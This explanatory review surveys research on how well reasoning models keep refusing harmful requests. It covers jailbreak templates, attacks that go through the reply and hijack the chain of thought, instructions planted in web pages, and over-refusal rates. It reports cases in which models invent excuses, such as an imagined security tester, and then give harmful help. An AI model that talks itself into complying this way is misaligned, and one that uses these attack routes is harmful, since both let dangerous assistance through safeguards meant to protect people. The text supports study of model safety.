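# How Robust Refusals Are in Reasoning Models Across Different Harmful Questions

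## Reasoning models, refusals and jailbreaks

Large language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies that make them train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or committing bank fraud. Users sometimes get around these refusals, either deliberately or accidentally by phrasing a question in an unusual way. A refusal is robust to the extent that the model still refuses when the question changes.

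Most leading models today are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before giving a final answer. Developers adopted this method because it improves results in mathematics and programming. Its effect on refusals is much less clear, and measurements of it depend a good deal on which harmful questions researchers ask.

### From question to answer

A chat model (here, a language model without a chain of thought) begins its reply with the first token it produces. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that such a model must therefore decide whether to refuse or comply at the boundary between the user's question and the reply, because the opening words ("Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can") commit it. A reasoning model could decide before the chain of thought starts, anywhere along it, or at the switch from the chain to the answer.

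Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, write the process as a product of probabilities, which in simplified form is:

$$P(c, a \mid q) = P(c \mid q) \times P(a \mid q, c)$$

Here q is the user's question, c is the chain of thought and a is the final answer. The first factor is a product with one term for each token of the chain. The model draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the question and the tokens already written. It then draws the answer, with probabilities that depend on the question and the whole chain. So the same question can produce a refusal on one try and harmful help on the next. Yamaguchi and colleagues allowed for this by sampling five chains per question and five answers per chain.

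### How developers train reasoning and refusal

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek made a reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. Training rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning inside marked tags, and compared it with the average of its group. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning, but its chains of reasoning grew longer during training, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

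That reward did not cover safety. DeepSeek introduced refusals in the released model, R1, when it added worked examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. A separate reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored R1's responses. DeepSeek used general instructions and learned rewards like this one only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked teaching R1 to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

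OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains refusals in two stages, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. The supervised stage uses examples. Engineers give a reasoning model a risky prompt together with the written safety policy, record the chain of thought and answer that result, and discard unsafe cases. They then train on what is left with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to bring the policy up by itself (the approach goes by the name deliberative alignment). In the reinforcement stage, reward models grade new responses. For earlier models such as o3 the grade depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5 the company multiplied two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety:

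$$r = h \cdot s$$

A plainly unsafe response has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low h, so it gets little reward. The highest-reward response to a risky question is often a partial answer that gives general information but no working detail. This makes refusals harder to measure, since a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful help.

A developer can make a reasoning model more cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DeepSeek made several this way. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two of them, which learned from about 800,000 samples of R1's output. They note that DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to these models and documents no safety training for them. Academic studies rely heavily on small distilled models because they are free to download and cheap to run, so a finding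 about "reasoning models" may in fact describe models that nobody directly taught to refuse.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are templates, with fixed wording and a slot where a user can insert different harmful questions. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in some stated set. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tried. Definitions vary, and the safety organisation FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of questions in at least one subject area, or domain (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

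The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful questions on which the model gives harmful help. Another language model usually judges whether a response counts as harmful help. Judges commonly read only the final answer, so dangerous detail in the chain of thought may not count. When DeepSeek trained R1, its safety score covered the reasoning as well. ASR@N gives the attacker N attempts at each question and counts the attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite, the share of cases in which the model avoids unsafe help on all n attempts.

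Attack results also depend on which safeguards are tested. Companies often use layered safeguards, in which separate systems screen the inputs, reasoning or outputs of a model that already has refusal training. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model with its production safeguards switched off. Timm and colleagues used the companies' public interfaces, so they tested the models together with whatever safeguards were in place. A low ASR in the FAR.AI test may therefore be due mostly to those other layers rather than the model's own refusals.

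A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero and would be useless. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, therefore pair ASR with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless questions that a model refuses, and describe the two as in tension. Yang and colleagues tested a small distilled DeepSeek model that gave harmful answers to 37.3% of questions in one standard set and refused 5.2% of harmless ones. A training method called SafePath, which teaches the model to open its chain of thought with a reminder about safety, cut harmful answers to 2.6% but raised over-refusal to 74.8%. Another method, STAR-1, did better on both measures, with an ASR of 0.3% and over-refusal of 25.2%, though its over-refusal was still far above the original model's.

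### What an average can hide

Even when both rates are known, a single figure for a set of questions can mislead. For example, a hypothetical test might have four harmful questions, two on fraud and two on biological weapons, and three jailbreak templates.

| Question | Template A | Template B | Template C | ASR for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: forging an invoice | help | help | refusal | 67% |
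| Fraud: posing as a bank | refusal | help | help | 67% |
| Biological weapons: obtaining materials | help | refusal | help | 67% |
| Biological weapons: growing a pathogen | refusal | refusal | refusal | 0% |
| **ASR for the template** | 50% | 50% | 50% | **50%** |

The ASR is 50% overall and for each template. The model refuses the question about growing a pathogen under all three templates, but a model that complied at random half the time on every question would have about the same ASR. An attacker who tries all three templates gets help on each of the other three questions, so the ASR with three attempts is 75%. If the outcomes in the table are fixed, more attempts with the same templates would not raise it.

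Template B works on both fraud questions but on neither of the biological ones. It counts as a universal jailbreak under a rule like FAR.AI's, which requires success in a single domain, but not under a rule that requires success on most of the whole set. If a developer blocked template B, the model would be safer on fraud questions but no safer on biological ones.

### Three ways in which questions vary

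Developers do not guard equally against harmful questions on every subject. AISI's testers often found it much easier to jailbreak a model on requests unrelated to biological misuse than on requests related to it. Safeguards also had gaps within a single category, where models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Whether a model refuses can depend on how a request is worded, even when the information requested is the same. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for identical technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that stated the aim more bluntly. Neither prompt was an elaborate jailbreak. But the innocent reading of such prompts is often correct. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to light a firework display may be planning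 a party, as in the opening example of OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a web summary of the same work. Yuan and colleagues call these prompts dual-use and distinguish them from clearly benign and clearly malicious ones.

The o3 pair also shows that a change in wording can change whether a question states its harm or leaves the model to infer it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) isolates this difference by presenting the same harmful goal either word for word or in fragments that the model has to piece together. With no filler text around the request, models on average stayed safe 100% of the time when the goal was explicit and 52% to 60% of the time when they had to assemble it, depending on the kind of inference. In the longest texts, the figures were 95% and 42%. A test set of only explicit requests would have missed nearly all of this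 weakness.

Harm can be implicit in other ways. Timm and colleagues built a set of 180 questions that state no bad intent but have dangerous technical content, so a model needs some knowledge of chemistry or biology to recognize the danger. A companion set of 180 covers the same domains with plainly harmful questions. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which the user's intent is usually clear only from the whole exchange, not from any single message. These are different skills, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model good at one to be good at the others.

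### The disagreement about reasoning

OpenAI holds that reasoning strengthens refusals. According to its card for GPT-6 Astra, reasoning lets a model follow the company's policies more closely and better resist attempts to bypass them. Timm and colleagues share this general expectation, and ran most of their tests at high reasoning settings because they consider those the hardest to break.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, argue that training models to reason tends to weaken their refusals. They compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, or close equivalents. On one set of adversarial prompts, the safety score (one minus the ASR) fell from 80% to 20%. The reasoning models in that comparison were distilled, so missing safety training may account for some of the drop.

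Other studies find that reasoning has little effect either way on whether models comply. Ri and colleagues switched the chain of thought on and off in four open models and found that 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports a similar comparison for four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, in which reasoning changed the non-compliance rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

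AISI attributes robustness mainly to how much work a company has put into building and testing its defences. Across the models in one public attack competition, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). On this view, a reasoning model is well protected on the subjects its developer worked to defend, and the chain of thought is at most one of the tools for defending them.

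These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Kini and colleagues compare models before and after reasoning training, Ri and colleagues compare the same model with thinking on and off, and AISI compares rival systems. A model could lose some of its refusals in reasoning training, gain almost nothing from thinking about a given question, and still be hard to jailbreak on biology because its developer spent months on that subject. The positions disagree most about the effect of turning thinking on. If reasoning helps a model tell harmful questions from harmless ones, turning it on should lower the ASR without raising over-refusal. Ri and colleagues found no model that consistently improved on both. Three of the four shifted towards complying with more of both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, shifted towards refusing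 more of both.

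## The case that reasoning makes refusals more robust

The best case that reasoning strengthens refusals applies only to models that have learned a written safety policy and use the chain of thought to apply it. Such a model should refuse even harmful questions unlike any in its training data, because the policy covers them.

### Why a policy might cover unfamiliar questions

Ordinary refusal training shows a model many requests with good responses. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), jailbreaks and needless refusals persisted under this approach because models had to answer instantly and had to infer the safety standard from labelled examples without reading it. A model could do well on those examples by learning which words tend to go with refusals, then fail when a user phrased a request differently.

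OpenAI gives an example of a model reasoning its way to a refusal. A user asked, in a simple code, which payment method to use for an adult website so that the police could not trace the payments. In its chain of thought, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, went through the company's rule on assisting wrongdoing, and refused. The encoded text contained no alarming words, so a memorised link between words and refusals would have been of little use.

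*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) makes the related argument that a language model often has the knowledge to see why an unfamiliar request is dangerous but needs training to use it. The method therefore teaches a model to reason through every request using guidelines on matters such as the user's intent and the social context, and to rate the safety of its own reasoning from 0 to 1.

The obvious alternative is to train on the attacks themselves. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the goal of this adversarial training as:

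$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{t \in T} L(f(t(x)), y)\right]$$

Here x is a request, y is the correct response and f is the model. T is a set of changes to the request, such as rewordings, that leave the correct response the same, and L measures how wrong the model's response is. The goal of training is a model that does well even under the worst change in T. But the developer has to know T in advance, and attackers look for changes outside it. A policy can be written without such a list because it describes which responses are harmful, not all the ways someone might ask for them.

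Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI set out several conditions for this argument to hold. The model must be able to tell instructions apart from other text in its input. There must be a policy that determines the right response, and the model must know that policy and apply it correctly to requests unlike those it trained on. They claim that more thinking helps only with applying the policy, and they do not call it a complete solution even there.

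### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's method tries to teach a model the safety policy and give it practice in applying it. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. Staff write a separate policy for each category of sensitive request, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. For the supervised stage, OpenAI collects chains of thought and answers written with the relevant policy in the prompt, and a judge model that also has the policy filters out the bad ones. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model responds without the policy, and a reward model that has the policy scores the responses.

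Deleting the policy from the prompt matters most, because the model can then reproduce the chain of thought only if it has learned what the policy contains and when it applies. Earlier methods, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, also start from written principles, but they use them only to label responses, and the model trains on the labels. Deliberative alignment doesn't require people to write example answers, so OpenAI can generate a lot of training data cheaply.

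In the version of the reinforcement stage for GPT-5, which Yuan and colleagues describe, the reward models receive only the prompt and the final answer. A chain of thought that misstates the policy but leads to an acceptable answer would therefore get full reward. Only the supervised examples directly train the model to use the policy to reach its answer.

### From o1 to GPT-6

In 2024 OpenAI compared o1 with the non-reasoning models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reported that o1 was better both at resisting the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful questions, and at answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. This was notable at the time because measures that lower the ASR often raise over-refusal. OpenAI also reported that the training generalized well to safety scenarios outside the training data. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in both its reasoning and its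 safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

The two pyrotechnics prompts that o3 treated so differently suggest one way the method can fail. Yuan and colleagues print parts of o3's reasoning for both. For the blunt version, o3 quoted a rule against helping people make or use weapons. In the printed parts for the version that read like an engineering exercise, o3 did not mention policy, but treated the request as a technical calculation and planned a concise answer. It seems that a model consults the policy only after it has identified a question as suspicious, so the reasoning may never help it refuse a harmful question that looks innocent.

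GPT-5 did flag the engineering version as possible help with explosives, and it declined to give the numbers. Its training built on deliberative alignment but rewarded safe, helpful answers instead of correct refusals. To test whether this change mattered, Yuan and colleagues trained two reasoning models that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. The model with the newer training was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on plainly malicious ones. Both models could reason, so the improvement must have come from how OpenAI had trained them to use their reasoning.

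OpenAI now gives much of the credit for robustness to other kinds of training. In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) named deliberative alignment as the way its models reason about safety policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the later card for GPT-6 Astra keep the general claim that reasoning helps models follow policies. But OpenAI credits Astra's refusal of so many jailbreaks to "robustness training", in which automated attackers generate training data. This looks a lot like the adversarial training whose limits Zaremba and colleagues had described. OpenAI checked for those limits. Half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker it had kept out of training, and Astra also improved on earlier models against multi-turn attackers quite different from the ones it had trained on.

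Astra also learns OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, by working through a large and varied set of examples. This method may derive from deliberative alignment, but OpenAI's description is too general to tell.

Successive reasoning models have not become steadily safer either. On a set of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, the share of acceptable responses fell from 97.5% for GPT-5.2 to 93.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the later family. On hate, it rose from 92.7% to 98.2%. If refusals depended mainly on reasoning ability, both figures should have risen. The weak correlation AISI found between capability and robustness also suggests that reasoning ability is not the main factor. Some of OpenAI's safety scores also involve very little reasoning. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings,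 because those account for the vast majority of use.

### More time to think

A more direct test is to vary how long the same model thinks. Zaremba and colleagues did this with o1-preview and o1-mini in January 2025. They measured how often attacks succeeded as they increased the models' thinking time and the attacker's resources, such as prompt length or number of attempts. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

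Most of the tasks were deliberately artificial. In the mathematics tasks, for example, the model was instructed to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42, so it was unambiguous whether the attack had worked.

| Task | Attacker's aim | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | A particular wrong answer | Attacks succeed less often |
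| Answering questions from a web page with planted instructions | A particular word as output | Attacks succeed less often |
| Following clear-cut rules from OpenAI's specification | A broken rule | Attacks succeed less often |
| Harmful questions from StrongREJECT with new attacks | Help that the policy forbids | Attacks often keep succeeding |

In many of the clear-cut cases, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In some settings it rose at first, which the team attributed to models needing a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

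Harmful questions were the main exception. An automated attacker that could keep rewording a question often found a version the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy, and more thinking did not reliably prevent this. Human graders also struggled to agree on these cases. For example, it is hard to say where general information about plagiarising academic work ends and practical help begins. Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge, and a more careful judge cannot do much about a vague law. The rule-following tasks support this explanation, because more thinking helped when the attacker had the same freedom but the rules were clear.

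For refusals, this exception probably matters more than all the successes. Dual-use questions are ambiguous almost by definition, and even a model with unlimited time to think would need someone to decide how much detail is too much. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. The OpenAI team demonstrated an attack that makes a model think less, and speculated about others that would make it think unproductively.

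Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as Qwen3 could also become more robust when made to think for longer, assuming the attacker had no access to the chain of thought. When the attacker did have access, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could be because a longer chain has more chances to include something harmful. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, a chain of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of including at least one such step, and a chain of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance.

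*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra thinking helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, extra thinking added the most robustness to models that were already robust, and model size did not explain the pattern. Even light training on attacked inputs could increase the benefit of extra thinking. If the hypothesis is right, the argument from written policies is partly correct. Reasoning could help with a new combination of familiar elements, but it would help much less with a question whose elements are themselves unfamiliar, and it would add little to a model with weak safety training.

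### The ranking of 32 open models

The broadest comparison is *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study by Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026). They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). About 22,000 prompts came from five public question sets, two of which included a total of 56 jailbreak techniques. The team added four attacks that target the chain of thought, two through the user's prompt and two through the model's reply, which some programming interfaces let users alter. A judge model voted nine times on each response, which counted as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the answer contained harmful content.

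The three safest models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All three are reasoning models, and Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives a significant safety advantage. They suggest that by reflecting on what it has written, a model can detect that it is heading towards a harmful answer and avoid giving it.

The rest of their results cast doubt on this conclusion. Two of the three most vulnerable families, Seed-OSS and DeepSeek's distilled models, are also reasoning models, while Gemma-3-27B-IT, a chat model, was among the five least vulnerable models. When a company had trained separate chat and reasoning versions from the same base model, the reasoning version was generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks in the prompt. Larger models were also more vulnerable than smaller ones in most families, which is surprising if better reasoning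 protects them.

The ranking also depends heavily on how it was calculated. For each question set, the team took a model's highest ASR across the attacks on the chain of thought, then averaged these over the five sets. Attacks through the reply raised the ASR by 35 to 41 percentage points on average, while attacks through the prompt raised it by only 3 to 5. The ranking therefore mostly measures resistance to attacks through the reply, against which thinking helped most consistently. Under the stronger of these attacks, GPT-OSS-120B had an ASR of 0% on one question set with full thinking and 35.2% with its fast mode. This is evidence that reasoning can keep a model refusing under attack, but someone typing into an ordinary chat window normally can't use this kind of attack.

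The same calculation creates a problem for the headline claim. When a model had both a fast and a slow mode, Li and colleagues attacked it in both, and they treat the GPT-OSS models as belonging to this group. The scores that put GPT-OSS-20B first therefore appear to include its results in fast mode, where it was noticeably weaker against attacks through the reply. If it ranks first even with those results included, much of its lead must come from something other than thinking.

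Without any attack on the chain of thought, slow thinking did not make responses safer on average. Across four models on one question set, 16.3% of responses were unsafe with slow thinking, compared with 9.3% with fast thinking. Most of the gap arose because a response counted as unsafe if its chain of thought was harmful, even when its final answer was safe. Only 10.8% of the final answers with slow thinking were unsafe.

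In the team's tests of commercial models, an attack through the reply raised the ASR of Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, from 1.5% to 75.8% on one question set. GPT-4o-mini, an older chat model, stayed below 2%. A capable reasoning model can therefore still fail badly, but the comparison does not show that GPT-4o-mini is more robust, because the two companies' interfaces treat such inputs differently.

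### Separating reasoning from safety training

Li and colleagues acknowledge that safety data, training methods and effort are not comparable across companies, and they suggest that the gaps between families may reflect how much each company invested in safety. The known facts about the models' training fit this explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-20B went through deliberative alignment, while DeepSeek's distilled models have no documented safety training. Both write chains of thought, but they ranked near opposite ends. Li and colleagues suspect that more safety work also explains why Alibaba's newer models improved. So the ranking is decent evidence that deliberative alignment as a whole makes refusals more robust, but weak evidence that reasoning alone does.

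A cleaner test would give two copies of one model the same policy and training prompts. One copy would learn to reason about the policy before answering, and the other would learn to answer straight away. Researchers would then test both on kinds of harm left out of training. If the copy that reasons refused more of the harmful questions without refusing more harmless ones, the improvement would be due to reasoning.

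*FalseReject* (2025) partly supports this case. It compares reasoning models trained only on general chains of thought with ones also trained on chains of thought about safety. Models with only general training rarely refused harmless questions but did very badly on harmful ones. Those also trained on safety reasoning did better than non-reasoning models and still answered nearly all of the harmless questions in the over-refusal tests. This is encouraging for the idea behind deliberative alignment, since the models became much safer with little or no increase in over-refusal. But the benefit appeared only when the training included reasoning about safety.

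SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November 2026. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. According to SecureBio, the variants it assessed shared the same underlying checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and differed in their safeguards, so a difference in reasoning ability can hardly explain the change.

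## The case that reasoning training weakens refusals

Reasoning training usually starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests. Its developer then trains it on mathematics, science and code, which are unrelated to topics such as bombs or fraud, and afterwards the model often answers harmful questions it used to refuse. Researchers have offered three explanations: the new training may overwrite the old refusals, safety and reasoning may compete, or the chain of thought may let the model reason its way into complying. All three could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If overwriting alone explains the change, any long course of training without safety examples would weaken refusals to a similar degree, and the chain of thought would matter little.

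### Refusals lost in further training

Some of the first broad evidence came in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two chat models with their reasoning counterparts. The first pair was Meta's Llama 3.3 and R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. The second was DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share an underlying model. The table gives the share of responses that a judge model rated safe, with OpenAI's o3-mini for comparison.

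| Model | Broad policy test (5,694 prompts) | Cyberattack help (377) | Misuse of code tools (500) | Phishing (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (chat) | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| V3 (chat) | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| R1 (reasoning) | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% |

R1-70b was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests, although Llama's safety score on phishing was already close to the minimum. R1-70b also refused slightly more harmless questions, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything. R1 was safer than V3 on the broad policy test but less safe on two of the three cybersecurity tests. These results are consistent with the lack of documented safety training for distilled models such as R1-70b. o3-mini, also a reasoning model, was much safer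 than the other four.

The losses also depended on the subject. Llama 3.3 was more than 20 percentage points safer than R1-70b on questions about security risks, but R1-70b was 11 points safer on hate. Zhou and colleagues also found that when both models in a pair answered a question unsafely, the reasoning model's answer generally gave more help, so harm can increase even if the ASR stays the same.

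All these models are now old. In June 2026, Kini and colleagues published a wider comparison of open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, grouped by how their developers had trained them to reason.

| Training route | Reasoning models | Chat models compared | Safety score | Harmless moral questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written reasoning | s1.1 (1.5B, 7B, 14B) | Qwen2.5 at the same sizes | not compared | 82.7% |
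| Reinforcement learning | DeepScaleR-1.5B, two Qwen3-4B reasoning versions | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B | not compared | 15.8% |
| Distillation from R1 | DeepSeek's Qwen (1.5B, 7B, 14B) and Llama (8B) models | Qwen2.5 at the same sizes, Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 32.0% |
| None | The chat models themselves | | 80% | 0.5% |

The fall in the safety score comes only from the distilled models. The test covered violence, fraud, privacy, animal abuse and self-harm, but Kini and colleagues report only the overall score, so the fall could reflect a large drop on one subject or a moderate drop on all of them.

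The paired models are also less closely matched than they seem. DeepSeek's release notes list base Qwen and Llama models, not the chat versions, as the starting points for its distilled models of these sizes, and those base models may never have refused reliably. R1-70b is the exception. DeepSeek started from the chat version of Llama 3.3, and the loss was between 4 and 27 points. This comparison is cleaner and shows a much smaller effect, though the tests differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

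Refusals became more erratic as well as rarer. The s1.1 models refused most of the harmless moral questions, which asked only for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong". Some of these refusals probably reflected confusion about the answer format rather than caution, since the smallest s1.1 model refused every question when the prompt had no examples and none when it included five worked examples. The distilled models improved on privacy. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal data, they leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat models and 82.7% for s1.1.

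Kini and colleagues suggest that these changes come from drift, meaning that training shifts a model's responses in general and takes the refusals along. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid q)}{Q(y \mid q)}\right]$$

Here q is the question, y is a response, P is the reasoning model and Q is the chat model. The divergence is zero if the two models respond identically, and it grows as the reasoning model produces responses that would be unlikely from the chat model. Like the probability of a response, the divergence splits into one part for the chain of thought c and one for the answer a:

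$$D_{c,a} = D_c + \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\left[D_{a \mid c}\right]$$

Training could therefore change the model's behaviour a lot by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought, even if it barely changes how the model gets from that chain to an answer.

For the 1.5B models on harmless moral questions, the divergence was 19 after reinforcement learning, 27 after distillation and 410 after imitation of written reasoning. The order matches the refusal rates in the table. But the divergence adds up over every token, so a model that writes more will tend to score higher. The team did not measure divergence on the harmful questions used for the safety score, and they describe the analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

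*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of 26 models, found that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable than ordinary language models to risks that reasoning introduces, such as hijacking of the chain of thought. Because ordinary models have no chain of thought to hijack, this is better evidence that reasoning gives attackers new openings than that models lose the refusals they had.

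### Whether safety and reasoning compete

If reasoning training removes refusals, a developer could repeat the safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, argue that this works but reduces the model's reasoning ability. Their main test used s1.1-32B, a larger relative of the models above, made by training a Qwen chat model on about 1,000 worked examples.

The model was trained on one of two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same short thought and a refusal, while SafeChain has a long chain of thought written for each question. The harmful score below is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer. AIME 2024 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

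| Model | Harmful score | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 65.2% | 40.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 91.6% | 58.6% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 87.4% | 51.5% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at mathematics and science than the chat model had been before any reasoning training. That is more than a trade of reasoning for safety. A thousand copies of the same short thought probably taught the model to stop thinking. SafeChain did less damage, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the original chat model. (The AIME drop from 40% to 30% sounds large, but the test has 30 problems, so it amounts to three of them.)

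Results for two other reasoning models suggest that safety training doesn't reduce reasoning ability by a fixed amount for each gain in safety. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's GPQA score by 8 points without making it safer, as its harmful score went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The same training lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model by only 1 point, and its harmful score fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the GPQA drop was small because SafeChain came from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, so the examples resembled what the 32B model already wrote.

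The study has weaknesses as a test of refusals. It doesn't measure over-refusal, and some of its questions are fairly mild. The printed example asks for a Spanish swear word, and the correct answer counts as harmful.

The order of training matters more for the argument. Huang and colleagues trained on safety after reasoning, with no reasoning examples mixed in, and they limit their claim to that sequence. A model trained only on refusals can forget mathematics for the same reason that it forgets refusals when trained only on mathematics. Researchers have since proposed several methods that are said to avoid the trade-off between safety and reasoning, and even simply changing the data mixture seems to help a lot.

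### How models talk themselves into complying

Evidence that reasoning training weakens refusals comes from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025), which examined why harmless training has this effect. The study tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 plainly harmful questions without any jailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models, compared with under 5% for the models they were trained from. The threshold was low, since an answer counted as harmful if it contained a single useful detail.

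In many of the chains of thought, the model recognised that the request was harmful and then found a reason to answer anyway. One model, asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, answered after supposing that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nobody had mentioned one. In other chains, the model assumed that the question was for a story or for research, or speculated about legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found none of the most common phrases of this kind in the training data for s1.1, so the model had not simply copied them.

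The models generally identified the requests as harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought noted the harm. When asked directly whether each question was safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. This accuracy is limited evidence that they can tell harmful questions from safe ones, because every question in the set was harmful and a model that always replied "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

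The best evidence that the excuses matter comes from the internal activity of s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach identified two patterns in it, one that tracks the model's readiness to comply and one that tracks how harmful it rates the request. In 102 cases they labelled by hand, the compliance measure rose by an average of 3.1 after an excuse, and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it was no longer an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged, the measures changed by only −0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Artificially raising the harmfulness measure after an excuse also brought refusals back.

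A sentence in the chain of thought can push a model towards complying, but such self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In s1.1-7B, the compliance measure was already high at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, whereas in the original chat model it was strongly negative at that point. Reasoning training had made the model more likely to comply from the start, and the excuses in its reasoning added to that effect.

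### How much fifty safety examples restore

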